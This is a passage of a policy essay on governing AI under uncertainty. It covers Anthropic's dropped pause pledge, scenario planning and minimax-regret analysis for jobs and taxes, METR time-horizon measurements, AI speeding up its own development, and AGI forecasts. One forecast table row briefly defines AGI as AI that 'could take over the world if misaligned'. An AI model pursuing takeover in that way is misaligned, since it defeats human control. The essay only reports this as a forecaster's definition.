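Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, citing the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. They think the government appeared to abuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But supervision by elected politicians is a weak safeguard if those politicians misuse the power themselves. A reader of Bullock's article noted that the Supreme Court had ruled on June 29 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and expected this to make it hard for the agency to build an expert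 staff. A capable agency could therefore lose its experts or its independence before it was needed.

### Is it too convenient for AI companies?

A strategy that postpones strict rules and has taxpayers pay most of the cost suits AI companies. Bullock discussed this concern in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. According to the essay, none of the companies the abandoned reporting rule would have covered objected to its basic idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested expanding CAISI's role.

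Industry support doesn't make the measures bad. Companies know a lot about which reports are easy to produce, and some of the proposals are less comfortable for them, such as protecting employees who report dangers and leaving state laws in force. Industry support is more concerning if preparation never leads to a decision, since a company could support more testing for years while opposing every rule that might follow from the results. Transformer's test of naming the triggers in advance would help here too, because a company that accepts a trigger written into law gives up some of its freedom to object later.

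### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic was the first company to publish an if-then policy, in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this commitment.

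Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The capability levels had also proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

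Competition was another reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. He says the original purpose was to push companies to improve their safeguards and to test practices regulators could later adopt, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. One reader replied on LessWrong that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

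The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Karnofsky had recommended such "escape clauses" in 2024. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, and they note that it kept its existing safeguards. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave a promise in its policy that it won't keep. But they worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own policies.

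This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary triggers, but weaker evidence against trigger laws. A law would bind every developer in the country, so a cautious company wouldn't fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying. But governments face foreign competition too, and may repeal or ignore a trigger when it becomes expensive. In the invented example, preparing is better than acting now only if the government is at least 42% likely to keep its promise.

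The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have required costly safeguards or a pause. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting an independent tester decide, but they would still have to choose how the tester should treat an ambiguous result. Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological and chemical risk was low. A law with that standard would have taken effect then. Karnofsky's account implies that a law requiring compelling evidence of high risk would still not have taken effect more than nine months later.

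## The case for policies that hold up in several futures, with jobs and public finances as the example

Officials who can't agree whether AI has reached a trigger may still agree on a policy that does tolerably well either way. To find one, they would list several plausible futures, work out how each policy would do in each future, and choose one that never does very badly. Jobs and public finances are a good test of this advice because a finance ministry sets taxes and benefits that last for years, and the best choice seems to depend heavily on how fast AI changes work.

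### Looking for the future in which a policy fails

The simplest version of the method is scenario planning. Planners write a few contrasting but believable accounts of the future, then ask how a policy would do in each. They change the policy where it fails and test it again.

One example is a retraining programme that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists about in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). It would give workers displaced from industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year, for up to two years, in training credits, career advice and help with moving, funded by a small payroll tax. If AI changes work slowly, few people need the programme, and employers elsewhere are hiring. If AI changes work quickly, people may spend two years training for a job that no longer exists when they finish. The payroll tax would also raise less as payrolls shrank, just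 when more people needed help. Officials could respond by funding the programme from general taxation and by giving people an income while they look for work, even if they don't take a course. They would then test the amended programme against the same futures.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes robust decision making as stress-testing strategies across hundreds of plausible futures instead of relying on a contested forecast. To test a retraining programme, for example, analysts might use a computer model to vary how many jobs disappear, how long people take to find new ones and how much tax the government collects. They would then look for what the cases in which the programme failed have in common. If it failed mainly when people took more than a year to find work, officials would know which statistic to watch and which part of the programme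 to repair, without having to agree on how likely such long job searches were.

Mengesha argues that governments planning around a single forecast tend either to stall because they can't agree on it or to trust it too much and fail when the future turns out differently. Testing policies against hundreds of possible futures helps with both problems, but those futures all come from a model that somebody wrote. If AI lowered people's pay without putting them out of work, for example, a model that tracked only unemployment would miss the drop in pay however many times analysts ran it.

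### How Britain and the OECD wrote their futures

British officials wrote the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) for the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, after consulting more than 70 experts. They started with five important questions that were hard to answer: how capable AI would be, who would control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each question they defined two extreme but plausible answers for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They removed the combinations that didn't make sense and cut the list to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

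The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updated the set, rewriting every scenario but keeping most of the method. It added job losses as a sixth question because the first set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment.

Neither set of scenarios gives probabilities. Both leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can insert their own policies and see what changes. But the first set excludes largely favourable futures by design. This makes it good for finding where a government would be unprepared, but much worse for finding where it would waste money, since most of the futures contain a problem that seems to need a new policy. The 2026 set partly corrects this by adding a scenario called Augmented Growth, in which AI mostly helps workers and the economy booms.

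The OECD's scenarios describe what AI will be able to do more than how it will affect society. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research, extrapolated past trends and interviewed nine technical experts. An OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts. The *International AI Safety Report* used the paper's four scenarios, which range from stalled to accelerating progress. The paper also sketches variants, including one in which AI is capable only in digital settings. That variant matters to a finance ministry because accountants could lose work while builders did not.

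Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities either. But the performance their experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. The experts had little confidence in these predictions and considered a much wider range plausible. Still, an official who gives all four scenarios equal weight is ignoring the experts' predictions.

The British and OECD scenarios are not entirely independent. One of the nine experts was Jonas Sandbrink of Britain's AI Security Institute, which later helped the Government Office for Science with its update. Any agreement between the two sets is therefore slightly weaker evidence than if separate teams had written them.

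The two sets differ on the slowest future. Hobbs and colleagues consider it plausible that AI in 2030 will be about as capable as it was in late 2025. In the British set, even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026, and progress slows only after 2028. A policy could therefore work in all five British futures and still be a mistake if progress stopped next year.

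### Equally capable AI, very different public finances

The British scenarios are more useful than the OECD's for economic policy because they describe jobs, wages and growth. The following table summarises them.

| Scenario | AI capability in 2030, from 1 to 5 | Jobs | Growth and public finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Very little extra growth |
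| Open Frontier | 1 | Significant layoffs in technology, finance and professional services | Modest extra growth |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Stable unemployment and many new roles | A boom, with real wages growing as they did in the 2000s |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | Unemployment at recession levels | Weak growth, falling income-tax revenue and rising welfare costs |
| Take-Off | 5 | Unemployment above recession levels | Growth like that of the post-war boom, with gains concentrated among owners of assets |

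AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but the first is the best case for public finances and the second is close to the worst. In Augmented Growth, firms mostly use AI to produce more, and people stay involved in most tasks. In the Transformation Economy, firms use it to replace staff, only half of those workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. A government that tracked only models' test scores would not know which of the two it was heading for.

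Retraining would probably work in Augmented Growth, where employers need people to integrate and oversee AI. In the Transformation Economy, the new jobs involve manual skill, physical presence or human contact, and many pay less. Training in care work or construction might help people there, but courses in using AI would help little. So officials who fund retraining should be able to quickly change what the courses teach.

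In their survey, Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreement about growth and employment came mainly from different beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. They may overstate this, because their calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one category and so counts disagreement about which of those is more likely as disagreement about economics. Their results still support the conclusion from the British scenarios that the speed of AI progress alone is a poor guide to economic policy.

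### One baseline or several

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections and cost estimates for the United States Congress, works from a central projection called a baseline. The baseline lets legislators compare two bills on the same assumptions, but a bill's estimated value then depends on the future turning out close to it.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that the CBO expects about 62.2% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, close to today's level. The median economist in the survey forecast 55% if AI progress is rapid. Judged against the CBO's baseline, a programme designed for a much smaller workforce would look expensive and unnecessary.

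The economists expect the American economy to be about 25% larger in 2050 under rapid AI progress than under the progress they think most likely, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. But they also expect workers' share of output to be 45% instead of 50%. If those shares applied to the whole economy, total pay would be only about 13% higher, while income from capital would be about 38% higher. A government that relied on taxing wages would collect more than in the most likely scenario but would miss much of the gain.

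On these figures, rapid progress strains a tax system that relies on wages but doesn't cause it to collapse. In the British Transformation Economy, income-tax revenue falls outright. Both accounts describe very capable AI, but they differ on revenue, so an official who wants to know whether tax reform is urgent would have to decide which is closer to the truth. RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025) describes possible benefits for productivity and the federal debt, but says that even the best analysis reveals little about the effects on jobs.

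The CBO could keep its baseline and also estimate the effects of a few large tax and benefit bills under a second set of assumptions. This would take analysts' time and give lobbyists two estimates to choose from, but it would at least show legislators which bills depend on the baseline being right.

Central bankers have used scenarios more openly. In a speech in February 2025, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve Board described two hypothetical futures. In one, firms adopt AI gradually and it mainly helps people do their existing work better. In the other, AI transforms the economy, with far-reaching consequences for workers and businesses. He applied the same approach to the labour market in a speech that May.

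A central bank can keep two futures in mind without choosing between them because it can change interest rates at its next meeting, whereas a tax reform may last for decades. But the bank's tools are limited. If people lose their jobs because spending has fallen, lower interest rates can help employers hire them back. If employers no longer need their skills, lower rates help much less, and might even encourage firms to buy more machines. The Federal Reserve can use scenarios to recognise this second kind of job loss, but it would have to leave most of the response to Congress.

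### Proposals sorted by speed

Another approach is to match policies to the speed of change. *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, did this with a collection of ideas offered for further research. For nearly any future, it listed training grants, tax incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers, the closing of corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for AI infrastructure. If change were moderately fast, governments could add taxes on computing power or on the text that models generate, and help for displaced workers modelled on existing aid for people who lose jobs to foreign trade. For very fast change, it listed larger measures: national wealth funds that own stakes in AI, value-added taxes, and new ways of taxing a growing AI sector.

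This approach is sensible in outline, because the government adopts the expensive measures only if it needs them. But the measures for the fastest change are among the slowest to set up. The United States has no national value-added tax, and a new one would require legislation, a collection system and time for businesses to adapt. A wealth fund takes years to accumulate enough money to pay anyone much. If a government waited until change was clearly rapid before starting on either, it would get them too late, so the proposals for fast change need some work in advance even if change looks slow.

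The speed of change is also a poor guide to which workers need help. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI substitutes for some workers and makes others, such as doctors, teachers and managers, more productive. The workers it substitutes for compete with AI for jobs, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper and better. Their pay falls however many of them AI displaces, and even while total output grows.

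If that is right, a benefit that people can claim only after losing a job would miss many of the people AI makes poorer. Governments could add wage insurance, which covers part of the loss when someone's pay drops. They could also cut taxes on the affected workers and pay for it from the gains made elsewhere. The model helps identify tax changes that leave every group of workers better off, but those changes depend on the pace of progress and on which kinds of labour AI replaces, so officials would need to know both to use it.

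### What economists would support

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists about six policies, as well as AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents estimated what each policy would do to growth and employment by 2030, first under the AI progress they expected and then under rapid progress. Four of the policies deal directly with workers' jobs or incomes:

- Retraining, in the form described above.
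- Unemployment insurance that replaces 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months for people displaced by automation, with wage insurance added.
- A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15% value-added tax.
- A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one.

| Policy | Economists' forecast of the change in labour force participation in 2030 | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
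|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.5 points, or +1 under rapid progress | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | None | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income | −2 points | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | +1 to +2 points | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The researchers asked about support only once, without naming a scenario, so the survey can't show whether economists who favour retraining would still favour it or switch to something larger if AI progress were rapid. Their written comments suggest that some might switch. Several doubted that retraining could keep pace with rapid automation, and some respondents thought a basic income would become inevitable.

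Economists' support for policies also didn't follow their forecasts. They expected the job guarantee to bring more people into the workforce than any other policy, yet hardly any wanted it. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, yet most supported it, some because they saw it as a way to stabilise society. This matters for anyone scoring policies in each future, because two analysts could agree on every economic forecast and still give a policy very different scores if they value security, freedom and public spending differently.

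Some evidence suggests that help for displaced workers can succeed in ordinary conditions. Karger and colleagues cite a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade, which found that this type of help shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised people's total earnings by more than $18,000. But those workers were looking for jobs in an economy where most other occupations were intact, so the result supports such programmes when change is slow and is much weaker evidence for them when change is rapid.

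### Choosing the smallest regret

Suppose officials have described three futures, in which AI changes the economy slowly, moderately or rapidly, and must choose one of three policies. They could fund retraining. They could create automatic unemployment support, which pays out more when unemployment rises, without a new vote. Or they could immediately overhaul the tax system so that it relies less on wages. The payoffs below are invented, and zero means society is as well off as it would be without the policy.

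| Policy | Slow change | Moderate change | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2 | 0 | −40 |
| Automatic support | 0 | 8 | −10 |
| Tax overhaul | −20 | 0 | 10 |

In this example, retraining does badly if change is rapid, because the government spends heavily preparing people for jobs that disappear. Automatic support costs more than the government can easily collect. The overhaul disrupts businesses unnecessarily if change is slow.

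Minimax regret is a way to choose a policy without assigning probabilities to the futures. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any policy could have achieved there. The best results in the three futures are 2, 8 and 10. If change is rapid, retraining yields −40 and the best policy yields 10, so retraining's regret is 50. Under this rule, officials choose the policy whose greatest regret across the futures is smallest.

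| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if moderate | Regret if rapid | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| Automatic support | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tax overhaul | 22 | 8 | 0 | 22 |

Automatic support holds up best across the possible futures. It is the best policy only if change is moderate, but its result is never more than 20 below that of the best policy.

Expected value can give a different answer, depending on the probabilities, so the table below uses three sets of them. The middle set comes from the survey, in which economists on average gave slow AI progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so they are only a rough stand-in for how fast the economy will change.

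| Probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid change | Retraining | Automatic support | Tax overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.62 | −17.9 |
| 0.386, 0.474, 0.14 | −4.8 | 2.4 | −6.3 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −23.6 | −4.4 | 2 |

Someone who is almost sure that change will be slow should choose retraining, and someone who thinks rapid change is likely should choose the overhaul. Under the regret rule, both would choose support instead. Support is worth only 0.78 less than retraining to the first person but 6.4 less than the overhaul to the second, so someone who expects rapid change has more reason to object to the rule.

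### Does this avoid guesswork?

Minimax regret is appealing because officials don't have to guess how likely each future is. But they still have to guess the payoffs, and small changes to those can reverse the result. If the overhaul would lose 15 in slow change instead of 20, its greatest regret would fall from 22 to 17, and it would beat automatic support. Any loss smaller than 18 would change the answer, and nobody can estimate the effect of an unprecedented tax reform that precisely.

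The −40 for retraining matters even more, and the survey gives some reason to doubt it. Several economists worried that retraining couldn't keep up, but the median economist expected it to bring more people into the workforce under rapid progress than under expected progress. If retraining broke even in rapid change, its greatest regret would be 10, and it would easily be the best choice by this measure. Disagreeing about whether retraining works can therefore change which policy looks best, just as disagreeing about probabilities can.

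The result also depends on which futures are included. Without the slow future, the overhaul's greatest regret would be 8 and the overhaul would rank first. Planners who left that future out because it made a dull scenario would then, in effect, be recommending a tax overhaul. Adding or removing a single row or column of the table can change the result in this way. The first British set of scenarios did include a future in which AI disappoints.

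The result can even depend on a policy that the rule rejects. Suppose an official adds a basic income to the list, with payoffs of −30, 0 and 13. Its greatest regret is 32, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best result available in rapid change from 10 to 13, which raises the greatest regret of automatic support to 23. The overhaul's greatest regret is still 22, so the overhaul now wins, although neither policy's payoffs have changed. An adviser who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which other policies to list.

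The rule also gives an unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. Officials can limit this by excluding futures they consider too far-fetched, but then they are still judging probabilities, just less openly.

The table is more useful for finding which probabilities would change the decision. With the original payoffs, automatic support has the highest expected value whenever the chance of rapid change is between about 7% and 28%, however officials divide the rest between slow and moderate change. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 25% can therefore agree on the policy. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them thought rapid change almost impossible or fairly likely. Officials still need payoffs to use the table this way, but they need only a rough range for the probability instead of a precise figure.

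Officials can also use the table to improve a policy. Automatic support fails in rapid change because the government runs short of money. Suppose legislators combined it with a trigger law that changed the tax system only if revenue from wages fell sharply. Preparing the law might lower the payoffs in slow and moderate change to −1 and 7, but having it in place might raise the payoff in rapid change from −10 to −2. The amended policy's greatest regret would be 12. It would still rank first if the overhaul's loss were 15, or if the basic income were added to the list. Retraining would rank above it if retraining broke even in rapid change, so officials would also want better evidence on retraining.

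This is more or less what robust decision making recommends. People who use the method write down their guesses and then learn which ones matter, which is a stronger argument for it than the claim that it avoids guesswork.

### Have scenarios changed a decision?

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is evidence that officials found them useful, but not that any department chose a different policy because of them. Other governments have held similar exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, for example, co-hosted a one-day workshop in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The published summary is meant to enrich discussion, a modest goal that is hard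 to check.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, used the OECD's scenarios to design a framework that public bodies could follow whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. The framework includes regular monitoring of what AI can do, if-then commitments, and reviews every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that the article provides no original test of the framework.

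Scenarios may have changed decisions without outsiders knowing, since governments rarely publish the advice behind a policy or the options they rejected. A department could provide better evidence by recording its original plan, the future in which that plan failed a stress test, and what it changed afterwards. It could publish the record a few years later, once the advice was no longer sensitive.

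The effects may also be hard to find because many officials would have supported the recommendations in the first British set without reading any scenarios. Its three "low regret" areas were reducing bias in AI, improving people's skills, and cooperating more closely with other countries. It left open the questions on which advice would have mattered most, including how freely developers should publish their models, whether to slow AI down, and how to share the benefits.

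Governments may be unable to carry out even the low-regret measures. In three of the five scenarios from 2026, cooperation between countries scores 2 or less out of 5. Closer cooperation would help in those futures, but a British minister could do little to bring it about. A stress test should therefore cover whether the government could carry out a policy in each future, as well as whether the policy would work.

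Mengesha offers a more general explanation for why governments and companies do too little of this work. Preparing for several futures benefits many people a little, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow down, hold money in reserve or keep staff on standby. Someone also has to keep collecting the data that would show which future is arriving. Without steady funding, this becomes an occasional check that comes too late to give warning. The scenarios also need updating. The Government Office for Science rewrote all of its scenarios within three years, even though both sets describe 2030.

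## Will AI change everything or only some things?

Officials who prepare for several futures still need some idea of which one is happening. The evidence is confusing partly because people use it to support three separate claims: AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, people are quickly adopting them, and society is quickly changing as a result. Each can be true without the next. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same three stages in their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and point out that a computer scientist who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

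Different policies depend on different stages of AI's development and use. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if only its developer can use it. A labour ministry can learn more from wages and employment than from what a model can do.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt them. It then fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The time horizon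 therefore grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every five months.

A long horizon is easy to misread. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in May that METR's chart covers only software work, and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's estimate for Mythos was about 16 hours at 50% success, but only 4 hours at 80%. On the kind of curve METR uses, those two figures imply that halving a task's length doubles the odds of success, from even at 16 hours to 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 4 hours. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, Mythos would reach 95% success only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why a model can astonish a programmer who checks its work and still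 be inadequate for a hospital that can't accept one error in a hundred.

### Why the newest estimates are shaky

METR's tests can no longer measure the latest models precisely. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 therefore had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." By August, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

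METR also has little direct evidence about how long the longest tasks take people. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The revision also changed the trend. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4 had changed, but METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the ratio between the two estimates 3.6 times as large.

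Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 less impressive than it looked, but not the progress since then, because OpenAI's o1 had already reached 40 minutes in December 2024.

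These problems make the rate of improvement uncertain, but models have almost certainly improved. Even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is above METR's central estimate of 3 hours for GPT-5, which is only half a year older.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a broader score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam observes that the index has risen steadily for years, and that a gain of about five points has coincided with a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Steady progress on the index therefore looks explosive on METR's scale. Marcus pointed out that Mythos, which caused alarm when METR published its time horizon, was close to the index's existing trend. An official who sees a dramatic chart should check whether a second measure shows the same jump.

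### Work that is hard to score

METR's original tasks were unusually convenient for testing. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasises that a computer could score all of them, that none involved working with other agents, and that few punished mistakes. METR itself had acknowledged these limits. The limits matter because developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in mathematics and programming than in work where success is unclear or takes months to confirm.

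In November, METR tested this difference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations of public models, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

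AI can also be too expensive for a task it can do. METR compared AI agents with people in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% improvement in speed, but considers this figure very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best of six AI models was cheaper than people only on budgets of up to about $3,300. There are now newer models than the most successful of the six, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the limit may already be higher.

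Naam compares benchmarks with ordinary work at AI companies. Using figures published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Even after a full tenfold adjustment, the benchmark estimates would be three to four times as long, a difference of about two doublings.

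A gap of two doublings might last only a year or so. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. The evidence is that AI's success rate on real tasks at OpenAI improved much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. This evidence covers only a few months at one company. Staff may also give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. But if the gap kept growing for another year, that would be a strong reason not to base policy on benchmark trends.

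### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks this autumn and published its findings on November 5. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes this as roughly two years of earlier progress in one. METR's estimate beyond this index was also about double, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

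METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without that help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. He also thinks Anthropic gained some of its speed by catching up with competitors.

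Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research.

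The result depends heavily on models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. So an official without access to the internal models could reasonably reach a different conclusion from METR's.

Naam's point about short tasks is compatible with the rapid progress METR reports. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and they can save a lot of time on hundreds of short tasks without trusting it with a long one. AI can therefore speed up research substantially before it can do research alone. But if people still have to choose the problems and judge the results, their time may eventually limit the speedup.

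### From use to economic change

People have taken up AI very quickly by some measures. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But user counts don't distinguish between someone who occasionally asks for help with an email and a company that has reorganised a department around AI. Only the reorganisation is likely to change how many people the company employs.

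Whether AI helps also depends on the task. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a later METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools date from early 2025 and are much weaker than today's, so the trial is now better evidence about people's judgement than about AI. It is a good reason to distrust staff estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic employees using its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR treated that estimate as very weak evidence.

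Sarma and colleagues also cite a study of Denmark that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. Chatbots had been widely available for little more than a year by then, and the study doesn't measure the effects of later AI agents. Larger effects may take longer, as they did with electricity. According to the "productivity J-curve" theory, a company's measured productivity can fall while it reorganises, then rise once the changes start to help.

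National averages can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose junior employees in the jobs most exposed to AI make up 2% of workers, and one in ten of them loses their job. Total employment would fall by only 0.2%, which could easily be lost in the economy's ordinary ups and downs. Statisticians can look at junior workers separately, but they have to rule out other causes. Employers often cut hiring before they dismiss experienced staff, so high interest rates could hurt junior workers too. A convincing study would compare junior workers in exposed jobs with equally junior workers in jobs that face the same economic conditions but are less exposed to AI.

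The evidence is strong that AI is improving rapidly on tasks that are easy to check, mixed on how much it helps people at work, and thin for large effects on the whole economy. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present. Whether it also supports their view of the next decade depends partly on how much future AI systems differ from today's.

### Forecasts of different events

Many forecasters try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The term usually means AI about as capable as people across a wide range of work, but forecasters define the event in very different ways. The table gives some median forecasts. Each forecaster considers the event equally likely to happen before or after the median date. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from many people, and Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027*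 scenario.

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AI passes a set of checkable tests that are easier than many definitions of AGI | About 2033 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
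| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI fully automates remote work | 2045 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| The same researchers | AI fully automates labour | 2116 |

The last two rows come from one survey, so the 69-year difference can't reflect different experts or different evidence. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires AI to spread through the economy as well as exist, but they also treat the difference as an effect of how the question was worded. The second explanation should worry anyone who uses these dates, because a machine that can do every task ought to be close to automating every job. The same group's 2022 survey gave a median of 2060 for the first question. That median moved by 13 years after a year of dramatic AI news, much less than the 69 years between the two questions.

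Different definitions explain only part of the gap between forecasts. Metaculus's forecast is for an easier event than Kokotajlo's, yet its date is later. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast the same event, AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs, but their medians were still far apart because they disagreed about how AI would develop.

A legislator should therefore ask what event a forecast is about before asking how likely it is. Another group of experts, assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute, expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a very large change, with AI mattering about as much as electricity did. Someone told only that the experts expect large effects could wrongly count them as supporters of either camp.

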